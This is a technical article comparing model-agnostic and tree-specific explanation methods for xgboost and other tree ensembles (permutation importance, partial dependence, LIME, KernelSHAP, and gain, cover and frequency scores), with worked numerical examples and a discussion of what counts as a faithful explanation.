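# Model-agnostic and tree-specific explanation tools for gradient-boosted trees

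## Tree ensembles, explainers and what counts as a faithful explanation

A decision tree predicts by putting a row of data through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature (a column of the table) with a threshold. A tree ensemble sums or averages the outputs of many such trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and xgboost is a widely used open-source library for fitting the latter. Lenders and hospitals use these models because they predict well from tabular data. A person can read one small tree but not five hundred at once, so people who have to account for an ensemble's predictions use an explainer, a procedure that takes a fitted model and reports how its inputs affect its predictions. Some explainers return attributions, which give each feature a number for a single prediction, and others return importances, which give each feature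 a number for the model as a whole.

A US lender that refuses a loan must by law send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that both the regulation and the purpose of the underlying law require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. If two explainers give different reasons for the same refusal, the lender needs a way to tell which is right. The answer depends on what the fitted ensemble contains and how much of it each explainer uses.

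### From leaves to a probability

Every row that enters a tree ends in exactly one leaf, and the leaf holds a number. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* writes the ensemble as a plain sum of these numbers over $K$ trees:

$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the value of the leaf that row $x$ reaches in tree $k$. Boosting adds the trees one at a time. Under squared error each new tree fits the residuals that the earlier trees left, as Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe; for other losses the gradient of the loss takes the place of the residual. A random forest instead grows each tree separately on resampled data and averages the results. The fitted objects have the same form either way, so a program that can read the trees of a boosted model can read those of a forest.

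For a yes-or-no outcome the sum is a raw score in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The library adds an intercept and then converts:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + F(x))}}, \qquad b = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting probability. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, xgboost has estimated it from the training targets since version 2.0 unless the user sets it. XGBoost's *Demo for prediction using individual trees and model slices* computes this sum manually for a four-tree model. It starts from the log-odds of $p_0$, adds one raw leaf value per tree, and converts the total to a probability only at the end. The result matches the library's prediction.

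The order of those steps matters for explanations because leaf values add up exactly on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. A contribution of +1 raises the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the score starts at 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if the score starts at 3.

### What a node stores

Xgboost can export a fitted model as a table with one line per node. Karbowiak (2018), in *EIX*, prints the top of such a table for a model that predicts which employees leave a company, fitted to 14,999 rows with 50 trees of depth two. The first tree begins like this:

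| Node | Feature | Threshold | If below, go to | Otherwise, go to | Gain or leaf value | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | satisfaction_level | 0.47 | 1 | 2 | 4302.0 | 2720.8 |
| 1 | number_project | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1224.5 | 758.8 |
| 2 | time_spend_company | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1770.0 | 1962.0 |
| 3 | leaf | | | | 1.056 | 316.0 |
| 4 | leaf | | | | 0.283 | 442.8 |
| 5 | leaf | | | | −0.370 | 1602.5 |

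Node 6, the last leaf, falls just past the end of the printout. By subtraction its cover is 359.5.

XGBoost's *Parse a boosted tree model text dump into a data.table structure* explains that the second column from the right holds two unrelated quantities under one name, which can mislead anyone who processes these tables. For a branch, it is the gain, the reduction in training loss credited to the split, and for a leaf, it is the leaf value. The full table also has a column for the branch that a row takes when its value is missing, which in this tree is always the "otherwise" branch.

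The first employee in the data has a satisfaction level of 0.38 and two projects. Since 0.38 is below 0.47, the employee's row goes to node 1, and since 2 is below 3, it then goes to node 3, which adds 1.056 to its score. Each of the other 49 trees adds a number in the same way.

Cover is the weight of training data that reaches a node, which XGBoost computes by summing the second derivative of the loss over the rows there. According to XGBoost's parameter guide, this sum is just the number of rows in linear regression. Under logistic loss, each row weighs $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current predicted probability. The root's cover of 2,720.8 divided by the 14,999 rows gives 0.181 per row, which matches a starting probability of about 0.238. The first tree alone moves the employee above from 0.238 to 0.47, and a row that earlier trees have already pushed to 0.99 weighs only 0.0099. In a classifier's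 later trees, cover therefore mostly reflects the rows whose predicted probabilities are not yet close to 0 or 1, and any explainer that uses cover to measure "share of the data" gives those rows more weight.

### One function, two trees

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, built an example small enough to check every method by hand. It has two features, X1 and X2, both between −1 and 1. The output depends only on their signs:

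| | X1 below 0 | X1 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X2 above 0 | output 1, probability 0.27 | output 2, probability 0.39 |
| X2 below 0 | output 2.03, probability 0.33 | output 2.03, probability 0.01 |

Two different trees compute this function. Tree A tests X2 first. If X2 is below 0, it returns 2.03. Otherwise it tests X1 and returns 1 or 2. Tree B tests X1 first and then has to test X2 on both branches, so it has four leaves, two of which return 2.03. For any row with both values present, the trees return the same number.

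The two trees store different information. Suppose each was trained with squared error on 100 rows in exactly these proportions, so that cover is a row count. Tree A records 34 rows in its first leaf and 66 at its second test, which divide into 27 and 39. Tree B records 60 and 40 below its root, then leaves of 33, 27, 1 and 39. Tree A does not record that its 34 rows divide into 33 and 1. This division matters more because the features are far from independent. If they were independent, the lower right corner would hold 13.6% of the data, but it holds 1%.

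Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that a real training run could produce either tree. Training algorithms pick the split that leaves the least variation in the outcome. The first split leaves a weighted variance of 0.160 in tree A and 0.158 in tree B, close enough that a slightly different sample could change which split the algorithm picks.

### Two kinds of access

A model-agnostic explainer uses the model only through its predictions. It changes a row, runs the model again and records how the output changes. It may also need background data (the rows from which it draws values for features it treats as unknown) or the true outcomes, if it measures how much the change increases the model's error. A tree-specific explainer reads the trees' splits, leaf values or sample counts. Wright and colleagues make the same distinction, between methods that use a model's internals and methods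 that use only features, predictions and target.

Methods that use only predictions can apply the same measure to a forest, a boosted model and a neural network. However, their explanations may be less accurate, according to Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, because they approximate the model's behaviour and ignore its structure. That is a fair warning about methods that sample, though the loss comes more from the limited number of queries than from the lack of access to the model's internals. Once we know that only the signs matter, four queries reveal every value the function above can take, and looking inside either tree would not improve this account of the function.

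An explainer that uses only predictions cannot distinguish tree A from tree B, because both return the same answer to every query. Tree-specific explainers can, but some use the trees' structure only to speed up a calculation whose result depends on the predictions alone. This is one reason the usual labels mislead. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list SHAP, a family of attribution methods, as model-agnostic, while Wright and colleagues list TreeSHAP, its version for trees, as model-specific. Both labels correctly describe the access each method needs, but they don't show whether trees A and B will get the same attributions.

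### Faithful to what?

Fidelity, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the fitted model computes. Applying this definition to the two trees shows that it is incomplete.

If "what the model computes" means its input-output function, trees A and B are the same model and should get the same explanation. This requirement is called implementation invariance, and Filom and colleagues treat violating it as a serious defect. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls it "concerning" when an explanation of a black-box model changes with the model's internals. This is surely the right standard for the refused loan applicant, since the order in which a tree ran its tests did not affect the refusal.

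But it can also be legitimate to explain the structure of the trees. An engineer may want to know which features the training algorithm found useful, where it placed its thresholds, or what would remain after pruning. If both trees were pruned to their first tests, tree A would depend only on X2 and tree B only on X1, so for the engineer's purposes they should get different explanations. These explanations are a problem only when someone mistakes a fact about a tree's structure for a fact about the function it computes.

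Explaining a model is also different from explaining the process that generated its data, which is often what people care about. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a risk model, reported by Caruana and others in 2015, that learned to predict a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. These patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The explanation that asthma lowers the predicted risk would be faithful to the model but dangerous to use as medical advice.

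Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap would remain however much models improved. Checking a model's reliability compares its predictions with outcomes, and checking an explanation's faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither check uses the mechanism of the phenomenon, so improving either one cannot establish that mechanism. In their view, a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis, given outside support, but cannot confirm one. The running example supports their argument. Filom and colleagues assume that the function is exactly the average outcome at each point, so both trees are as accurate as any model could be, but nothing in the trees or the function shows whether changing X1 in the world would change the outcome. Liu and colleagues make the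 more technical point that explaining the true relationship requires extra assumptions, such as independent features, because the model's predictions for feature combinations that never occur in the data are guesswork. Those assumptions aren't needed to explain only the model, since such predictions are part of what it does.

Explanations are often described as "true to the model" or "true to the data". When an explainer of the second kind treats a feature as unknown, it averages the model's output over the values that feature tends to take given the known ones. Suppose a model ignores X2 and returns 1 when X1 is above 0 and 0 otherwise. With the probabilities above, its average output is 0.40, but among rows with X2 below 0 the average is only 0.01/0.34, or about 0.03. X2 would therefore receive a sizeable attribution even though the model never uses it. This attribution is "true to the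 data" only in the sense that it reflects a real association there. It does not describe the function or identify a cause.

Measures of fidelity can conflict even when the agreed target is the input-output function. Shanklin and colleagues examine three measures and prove that any two of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency keeps only the features listed in an explanation and measures how far the score falls. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and measures the fall. Infidelity compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to the score if either of two duplicate features is present and 0.3 if a separate feature is present. All three are present, so the score is 1. One explanation lists a single duplicate, and another lists the separate feature. Keeping only the duplicate leaves a score of 0.7,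 while keeping only the separate feature leaves 0.3, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. Deleting the duplicate changes nothing, because the other duplicate is still present, but deleting the separate feature lowers the score by 0.3, so the second explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the use at hand. Near-duplicate columns are common in tabular data, so a fidelity score for a tree ensemble is of little use unless the reader knows which comparisons went into it.

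### The Shapley value

Many explainers of both kinds report Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when one knows only the features in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. The value of feature $i$ is

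$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two features. The average prediction is 5 with neither feature known, 10 with only feature 1 known, 3 with only feature 2 known, and 12 with both known. If feature 1 is revealed first, it adds 5 and feature 2 then adds 2. If feature 2 is revealed first, it subtracts 2 and feature 1 then adds 9. The Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of 5 and 9, which is 7, and that of feature 2 is the average of 2 and −2, which is 0. The two values sum to 7, the full rise from 5 to 12. Feature 2 gets zero even though it changes the prediction in both orders, because its two effects cancel.

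Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the values sum to the total change, features with identical roles get equal values, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for the individual games. Because of the last property, one can explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add the results, which also reduces the computation. The employee model has 19 input columns, so the formula for one feature has $2^{18}$, or 262,144, terms. A tree of depth two splits on at most three features, and Filom and colleagues show that the features absent from a tree drop out of its calculation, which leaves at most four terms per feature in each tree.

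In the running example, the point to explain has X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, and its prediction is 1. The mean prediction is 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 = 1.740, so the two Shapley values must sum to −0.740, whichever tree computes the function. Their difference is $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, where $v(\{1\})$ is the average prediction with only X1 known and $v(\{2\})$ is the average with only X2 known. To compute these averages, an explainer can fill in the unknown feature from background data regardless of the known one, which gives an interventional value. It can also follow the tree and weight both branches by cover at each split on the unknown feature, which gives a path-dependent value.

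## Importance and attribution from predictions alone

Permutation importance, partial dependence and KernelSHAP copy a row, replace some of its values with values from background data, run the model on the altered copy, and average the predictions over many such copies. LIME works in nearly the same way. These methods use only the model's predictions, which are the same for tree A and tree B, so any difference between the two trees' explanations comes from random sampling.

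### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts once one column no longer matches the rest of its row. Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, according to Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. One computes the model's average loss on rows with known outcomes, shuffles the values of feature $j$ among the rows while leaving the other columns alone, and computes the loss again. The importance is the increase:

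$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Bigl[L\bigl(y_n, f(\tilde{x}_n)\bigr) - L\bigl(y_n, f(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\tilde{x}_n$ is row $n$ with the value of feature $j$ replaced by its shuffled value, and $L$ is the loss. Breiman tested each tree of a forest on the rows left out of its training sample. For other models, one can use training or test data.

In the running example, suppose the outcome always equals the function, so the error before shuffling is zero. X1 affects the output only where X2 is above 0. In 27% of rows, X2 is above 0 and X1 is below 0, and a shuffled X1 has a 0.40 chance of landing above 0, which changes the prediction from 1 to 2. In another 39%, both are above 0, and a shuffled X1 has a 0.60 chance of landing below 0, which changes the prediction from 2 to 1. Each change adds a squared error of 1, so the importance of X1 is 0.27 × 0.40 + 0.39 × 0.60 = 0.342.

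Nearly all the error from shuffling X2 comes from rows where X1 is below 0. When shuffling changes the sign of X2 in these rows, the prediction moves by 1.03, which gives a squared error of 1.061. This happens in 0.33 × 0.66 + 0.27 × 0.34 = 31% of all rows. Where X1 is above 0, the prediction moves only between 2 and 2.03. The squared error averaged over all rows is 0.329.

These sums needed only the function's values, not separate outcomes. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule that, for a perfect predictor under squared error, permutation importance is the average squared change in the prediction. For an imperfect model, it also depends on where the errors lie, so it mixes what the model computes with how well it predicts.

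### Partial dependence

Partial dependence, which Friedman proposed in 2001, replaces the shuffled values with a single fixed one. It sets feature $j$ to the value $t$ in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$PD_j(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } t)$$

The result is a curve in the units of the prediction, computed without outcomes. With X1 set below 0, the model predicts 2.03 for the 34% of rows with X2 below 0 and 1 for the rest, for an average of 1.35. With X1 set above 0, the prediction for the rest rises to 2 and the average rises to 2.01. The curve for X2 falls from 2.03 below 0 to 1.40 above 0.

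The step of 0.66 in the X1 curve is the average of a step of 1 in 66% of rows and no step in the others. Individual conditional expectation plots show this difference because they draw one line per row before averaging. Here, some lines would be flat at 2.03 and others would jump from 1 to 2.

A point on a partial dependence curve is also an interventional value. The 1.35 is $v(\{1\})$ for any row with X1 below 0, and the 1.40 is $v(\{2\})$ for any row with X2 above 0. Liu and colleagues calculate partial dependence this way for another pair of trees with identical predictions and confirm that both trees have the same partial dependence functions.

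### LIME

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model to the predictions for many altered copies of the row. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write its objective as

$$\arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where $g$ is usually a linear model, $L$ is the squared difference between $g$ and the original model $f$ over the altered copies, $\pi$ gives copies closer to the row more weight, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

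The user therefore has to decide how to alter the row and how quickly the weight should fall with distance. Both choices strongly affect attributions for trees, because a tree's output is flat within a leaf and jumps at the edges. For example, consider two rows from the same leaf of tree A, the first with X1 = −0.2 and X2 = 0.6, and the second with X1 = −0.6 and X2 = 0.2. If the copies vary each value by up to 0.4 either way with equal weight, only X1 crosses its threshold around the first row, so X1 receives the whole attribution. Around the second row, only X2 crosses its threshold, so X2 receives it all. Around a row with X1 = −0.5 and X2 = 0.5, neither value crosses its threshold, and both attributions are zero. Hooker and colleagues note more generally that local explanations can entirely miss a threshold that is far from the observed rows.

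LIME can also switch features on and off instead of varying them. Lundberg and Lee treat this version as equivalent to replacing a switched-off feature with its mean, a shortcut they justify only for linear models with independent features. If the data in the running example are spread evenly over each quarter of the square, the means are −0.1 for X1 and 0.16 for X2. A row with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0 falls in the same leaf as this average row, so all four on-off combinations return 1. LIME therefore finds no effect of either feature, even though the prediction is 0.74 below the mean prediction.

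### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression and asked which weights would make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. Their answer is the method called KernelSHAP. Each data point in the regression is a subset $S$ of known features, its target is the average prediction $v(S)$, and the fit minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} w(S)\Bigl(\varphi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\varphi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

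for $M$ features. The weight is infinite when no feature is known or when all are, so those two subsets act as constraints: $\varphi_0$ must equal the mean prediction, and the attributions must sum to the difference between the row's prediction and that mean. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee that sum. Software can also use a very large number in place of infinity, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, suggests a million.

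The weights are largest for subsets with very few or very many known features. With 19 features, each one-feature subset has a weight of 0.053 and each nine-feature subset has a weight of about 0.000002. But there are 92,378 nine-feature subsets, so their total weight is still a fifth of the total for the 19 one-feature subsets.

With two features, the regression is small enough to do by hand. For the earlier row with X1 below 0 and X2 above 0, the attributions must sum to 1 − 1.740 = −0.740. The subset containing only X1 averages 1.350, which sets a target of −0.390 for $\varphi_1$, and the subset containing only X2 averages 1.400, which sets a target of −0.340 for $\varphi_2$. These targets sum to −0.730. Both subsets have weight ½, so the fit splits the missing −0.010 equally and returns −0.395 for X1 and −0.345 for X2. The Shapley formula gives the same numbers, whichever tree computes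 the function.

An exact answer requires $2^M$ averages because each of the $M$ features can be either known or unknown, and every resulting subset has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula. An explainer that uses only a model's predictions cannot infer an average it has not computed, because the model might behave unusually on just the rows that one subset produces. The employee model has 19 columns and therefore 524,288 subsets. With 100 background rows for each subset, explaining one employee takes about 52 million predictions. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) note in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that exact calculation is generally feasible only when a model has structure to exploit. Trees have such structure, and TreeSHAP exploits it by reading the leaves.

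Shapley values depend on how the method fills in unknown features. Lundberg and Lee define their target as the average prediction given the known values, which yields conditional Shapley values, but to make the calculation practical they assume that the features are independent and draw the unknown ones from all background rows. KernelSHAP therefore computes interventional values, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional and interventional values agree when features are independent and generally differ otherwise, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that the interventional value is zero for any feature the model never uses.

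### Sampling error

In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of subsets. It draws them in proportion to their weights and always includes the empty and full sets. Every sampled subset helps to estimate all $M$ attributions. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), a companion work to *shapr*, describes this as the method's main efficiency advantage.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the resulting error. They explained one prediction from a census income data set 250 times and compared the results with values computed from enough samples to converge. Nearly all the error was random scatter rather than bias. They also derived an unbiased version of the estimator and proved that its variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of sampled subsets. The original estimator has lower variance, which appears to fall at the same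 rate, so they recommend the original. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many subsets.

Pairing each sampled subset with its complement improves the estimates with little extra computation. For example, a sample in which only X1 and X4 are known is paired with one in which only the other features are known. Covert and Lee proved that this helps their unbiased version of KernelSHAP under a condition on the model, and saw a similar gain for the original in experiments. *Shapley Values* (2025) later supplied a proof for the original, along with an example in which 256 samples gave very accurate estimates on average. Pairing does not remove the error from using a small set of background rows, since every $v(S)$ is an average over them.

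Permutation importance also has sampling error, which can be large enough to change how features rank. In the running example, with 100 rows in the stated proportions, each feature's importance varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the importances of X1 and X2 differ by only 0.013. A single shuffle of each column would rank X2 above X1 about two times in five. The gap would reach twice its standard error after around 70 shuffles of each column. Pairing every row with every value of the feature removes the shuffling error, and takes 10,000 predictions per feature here.

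### Made-up rows

The other problem, which more queries do not fix, is that many of the altered rows are nearly impossible. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Shuffling either column of the running example makes it independent of the other, so 13.6% of the shuffled rows land in the quadrant with X1 above 0 and X2 below 0, which holds only 1% of the original data. This did not distort the calculations above, because the function returns 2.03 in that quadrant, almost the same as in the neighbouring ones.

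Tree B, however, has a separate leaf for the corner, fitted to one row in 100. Suppose the outcome in that row had been 4 and the leaf had learned to return 4. The middle column below repeats the original importances, and the last column gives the new ones. The bottom two rows of the table use a restricted shuffle, which exchanges values only between data rows with the same sign on the other feature.

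| | Corner returns 2.03 | Corner returns 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, ordinary shuffle | 0.342 | 0.878 |
| X2, ordinary shuffle | 0.329 | 0.885 |
| X1, restricted shuffle | 0.319 | 0.394 |
| X2, restricted shuffle | 0.315 | 0.393 |

Under the ordinary shuffle, a single training row more than doubles both importances and reverses their order. Whether this is a loss of fidelity depends on which inputs matter. The model returns 4 in the corner, so 0.878 is a correct average over the shuffled rows. But that average poorly describes the model's behavior on the rows the model will receive in use, 99% of which lie outside the corner.

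The same problem can affect the explanation of a single prediction. For a row with X1 above 0, KernelSHAP computes $v(\{1\})$ by drawing X2 from all background rows, and 34% of the resulting copies fall in the corner, compared with 2.5% of real rows with X1 above 0. Borgonovo and colleagues note that SHAP has the same problem as partial dependence because it performs the same operations here.

Hooker and colleagues tested how far this can distort a ranking. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the ninth had 1.2 and the tenth 1.5. When all features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 without changing the weights. With 2,000 rows, permutation importance for forests and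 neural networks ranked those two above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the ninth. The ranking for linear models stayed correct. The distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model, and most uses of tree ensembles have both.

A smaller simulation showed how the leaves of a random forest can make an irrelevant feature look important when it is shuffled. Only $x_1$ affected the outcome, but $x_2$ was closely correlated with $x_1$, so the data lay along a diagonal. In the empty corners, each tree predicts the average from whichever leaf extends there, and some of those leaves come from the end of the diagonal with the wrong value of $x_1$. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore changed with $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ moved many rows there. The experiments did not include xgboost, but boosted trees extend their leaves into empty regions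 in the same way, and I see no reason why they would avoid the problem.

These results need some care as evidence about fidelity, because Hooker and colleagues state that they are not auditing a fixed model. They treat a feature's importance as an estimate of what the same calculation would give for the true relationship, and they measure bias against that value. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the first version of the paper, adds that shuffling does not over-emphasise correlated features when applied to the true function. So part of what looks like an explainer's error accurately reflects the model's odd behaviour where it had no training data.

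Developers can hide a model's discrimination from KernelSHAP because it tests the model on unrealistic rows. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic rows but behave differently on the rows KernelSHAP generates. The explanations made the models look fair, and would mislead a regulator who relied on them about how the models treat real applicants.

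### Alternatives and their costs

The restricted shuffle in the table is a simple case of conditional permutation, which draws new values of a feature from its distribution given the others. This is easy with two features that each have two signs. With 19 columns, few rows match on all the other features, so one needs a model of each feature given the rest, and the explanation then depends on that second model.

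One common method predicts a feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce impossible values. In their example, two features lie between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points fell outside that range. Their fix converts each column to normal scores by rank, shuffles the errors on that scale and converts back, which keeps every value within the observed range. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted columns are jointly normal. That assumption can fail badly for categories, counts and columns calculated from other columns, which are common in real tables.

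KernelSHAP has a conditional version too, which *shapr* implements. In principle, it requires a separate conditional distribution for every subset of features, which Kumar and colleagues count among its main difficulties. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores, as in the earlier example of a model that uses only X1.

Another option is to remove a feature, refit the model and see how much the error rises. This avoids predictions far from the training data. In the running example, removing X1 leaves an error of 0.160 and removing X2 leaves 0.158. These are the weighted variances after the first splits of trees A and B, because the best model that uses only X2 is tree A cut off after its first split. The restricted shuffle gives exactly twice these values, since its replacement values add variance of their own.

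Refitting the model without each feature in turn takes one training run per feature. A more serious problem is that it explains the refitted models rather than the original. If two columns are duplicates, removing either one does not hurt performance, so both get an importance of zero even if the original ensemble relies on them heavily. Refitting may suit someone choosing which data to collect, but it is no use to a lender who has to account for the model that made the decision.

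Shuffling a column before refitting, instead of removing it, keeps the number of features constant. On data about hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and colleagues found that shuffling and refitting noticeably changed the ranking of 14 features. Temperature looked important under the ordinary forest measure but quite unimportant after refitting, so a user who kept only the top features might have chosen temperature over year. But when they added noise features that were correlated with useful ones, a test based on shuffling and refitting at the 5% level identified the noise as important far more than 5% of the time in many settings. Drawing the replacement values from their true conditional distribution given the other features brought the rate back to about 5%. They recommend combining conditional replacement with refitting, which requires the computation for both.

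Accumulated local effects (ALE), by Apley and Zhu, is the usual alternative to partial dependence for effect curves. It divides a feature's range into intervals. For the rows in each interval, it sets the feature to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and averages the difference between the two predictions. The running total of these averages, from left to right, gives the curve. Each row's feature value changes only slightly, so the made-up rows stay close to real ones.

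ALE is awkward to apply to trees because its formal definition uses the slope of the prediction, which for a tree is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The interval version still works, but the height it gives a jump depends on which rows share the jump's interval. If the data spread evenly over each quarter of the square, an interval from −0.3 to 0.1 gives X1 a step of 0.55, while one from −0.1 to 0.3 gives a step of 0.80. Partial dependence gives 0.66. Narrower intervals keep the made-up rows closer to the data but contain fewer rows, so the averages are noisier. Borgonovo and colleagues include ALE among the methods that extrapolate, but show that it extrapolates much less than free shuffling.

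### Models that only a prediction function can reach

The main advantage of working from predictions alone is that the explanation can cover the whole pipeline. Many deployed models include more than a tree ensemble. A pipeline may fill in missing values, combine columns and recalibrate the score before anyone sees it, and a stacked model may feed the outputs of an xgboost model and a neural network into a third model. A tree-specific tool can explain only the tree part, in terms of the columns that part receives. An explainer that uses predictions can treat the whole pipeline as one function and report on the columns people recognise.

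Applying the explainer to the whole pipeline can prevent some impossible rows. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features X1, X2 and an engineered feature equal to their product. An explainer that treats the product as a separate column will create rows in which the product doesn't equal X1 times X2. If the explainer changes only X1 and X2 and lets the pipeline calculate the product, this mismatch can't occur.

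The same approach works for a vendor's model that a customer can reach only through an interface, provided the interface accepts enough altered rows. Shuffling each column in the employee data once would take 14,999 × 19 predictions, or about 285,000. If the service charges per prediction or limits the rate of requests, the user may have to work with a sample and accept more sampling error.

The R packages DALEX and iml take this approach. The user supplies a fitted model, a data set and, where necessary, a function that returns predictions, and the same commands then work on any kind of model. Among the R tools compared in the review by Maksymiuk and colleagues, only DALEX with its extension DALEXtra covered all six categories, which were importance, effect curves and diagnostics, each for the whole model and for single predictions. For permutation importance, koalaverse's *Variable Importance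 Plots* explains that iml lets the user choose the number of shuffles and report the increase in error as either a difference or a ratio. In the running example, the difference for X1 is 0.342, but the ratio is undefined because the original error is zero. A model that nearly memorises its training data will have very large ratios on that data because its original error is close to zero.

Using the same measure for every model also lets users compare models. If a forest and an xgboost model predict equally well but shuffling age makes only one of them less accurate, the two may use age differently. Gain could not show this on a common scale because it depends on how each model was trained. Simulations by Hooker and colleagues suggest caution, though. They trained linear models, forests and neural networks on the same data, and the importances differed partly because the models behaved differently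 in regions without data. It is therefore worth repeating the comparison with a restricted shuffle before concluding that two models use a feature differently.

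## Importance from the record of splits: gain, cover and frequency

Xgboost computes its built-in importance scores by adding up numbers stored in the tree nodes during training. This takes almost no computation and requires no predictions or background data. However, the scores describe how the algorithm built the trees, and the results for trees A and B are opposite even though both trees represent the same function.

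### The gain formula

To compare possible splits, xgboost takes two numbers for each row: $g$, the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and $h$, the second derivative. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of these over the rows in a leaf, so that $H$ is the leaf's cover. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, approximate the change in the objective from giving the leaf the value $w$ as

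$$Gw + \tfrac{1}{2}(H+\lambda)w^2 + \gamma$$

The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large leaf values, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each leaf. The best value is $w = -G/(H+\lambda)$, which changes the objective by $-\tfrac{1}{2}G^2/(H+\lambda) + \gamma$. Write $s$ for the score $G^2/(H+\lambda)$ of a node. A split replaces one leaf with two, so it improves the objective by

$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s_L + s_R - s_I\bigr) - \gamma$$

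where $I$ is the node before the split, and $L$ and $R$ are its two branches. As XGBoost explains in its tutorial, $\gamma$ works as a threshold: a split that reduces the loss by less than $\gamma$ is not worth keeping.

The employee model from the first section can be used to check the formula, since Karbowiak left both penalties at their defaults of $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. The first tree's split on the number of projects produces leaves with values of 1.056 and 0.283 and covers of 316.0 and 442.8. Xgboost multiplies leaf values by a learning rate, 0.3 by default, before storing them. Undoing this gives $G_L = -1{,}116.3$ and $G_R = -418.8$, and the bracket comes to 3,930.7 + 395.3 − 3,101.5 = 1,224.5. The table of nodes lists the same number, so xgboost stores the gain without the factor of ½. This doubles the gain of every split and doesn't change their ranking.

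### Three scores that disagree

The R function that XGBoost's *Feature importance* documents returns three scores for each feature. Gain is the total gain of the feature's splits, cover is the total cover of the nodes where those splits occur, and frequency is the number of splits. The source code, XGBoost's *R/xgb.importance.R*, divides each by its sum over all features, so every column adds up to 1. These are the top six features in the employee model:

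| Feature | Gain | Cover | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfaction_level | 0.445 | 0.314 | 0.300 |
| time_spend_company | 0.233 | 0.187 | 0.169 |
| number_project | 0.163 | 0.129 | 0.146 |
| last_evaluation | 0.074 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| average_montly_hours | 0.068 | 0.164 | 0.177 |
| Work_accident | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.023 |

The frequencies are all multiples of 1/130, so the model's 50 trees contain 130 splits. The function therefore has to read only 130 nodes, whereas permutation importance needs hundreds of thousands of predictions.

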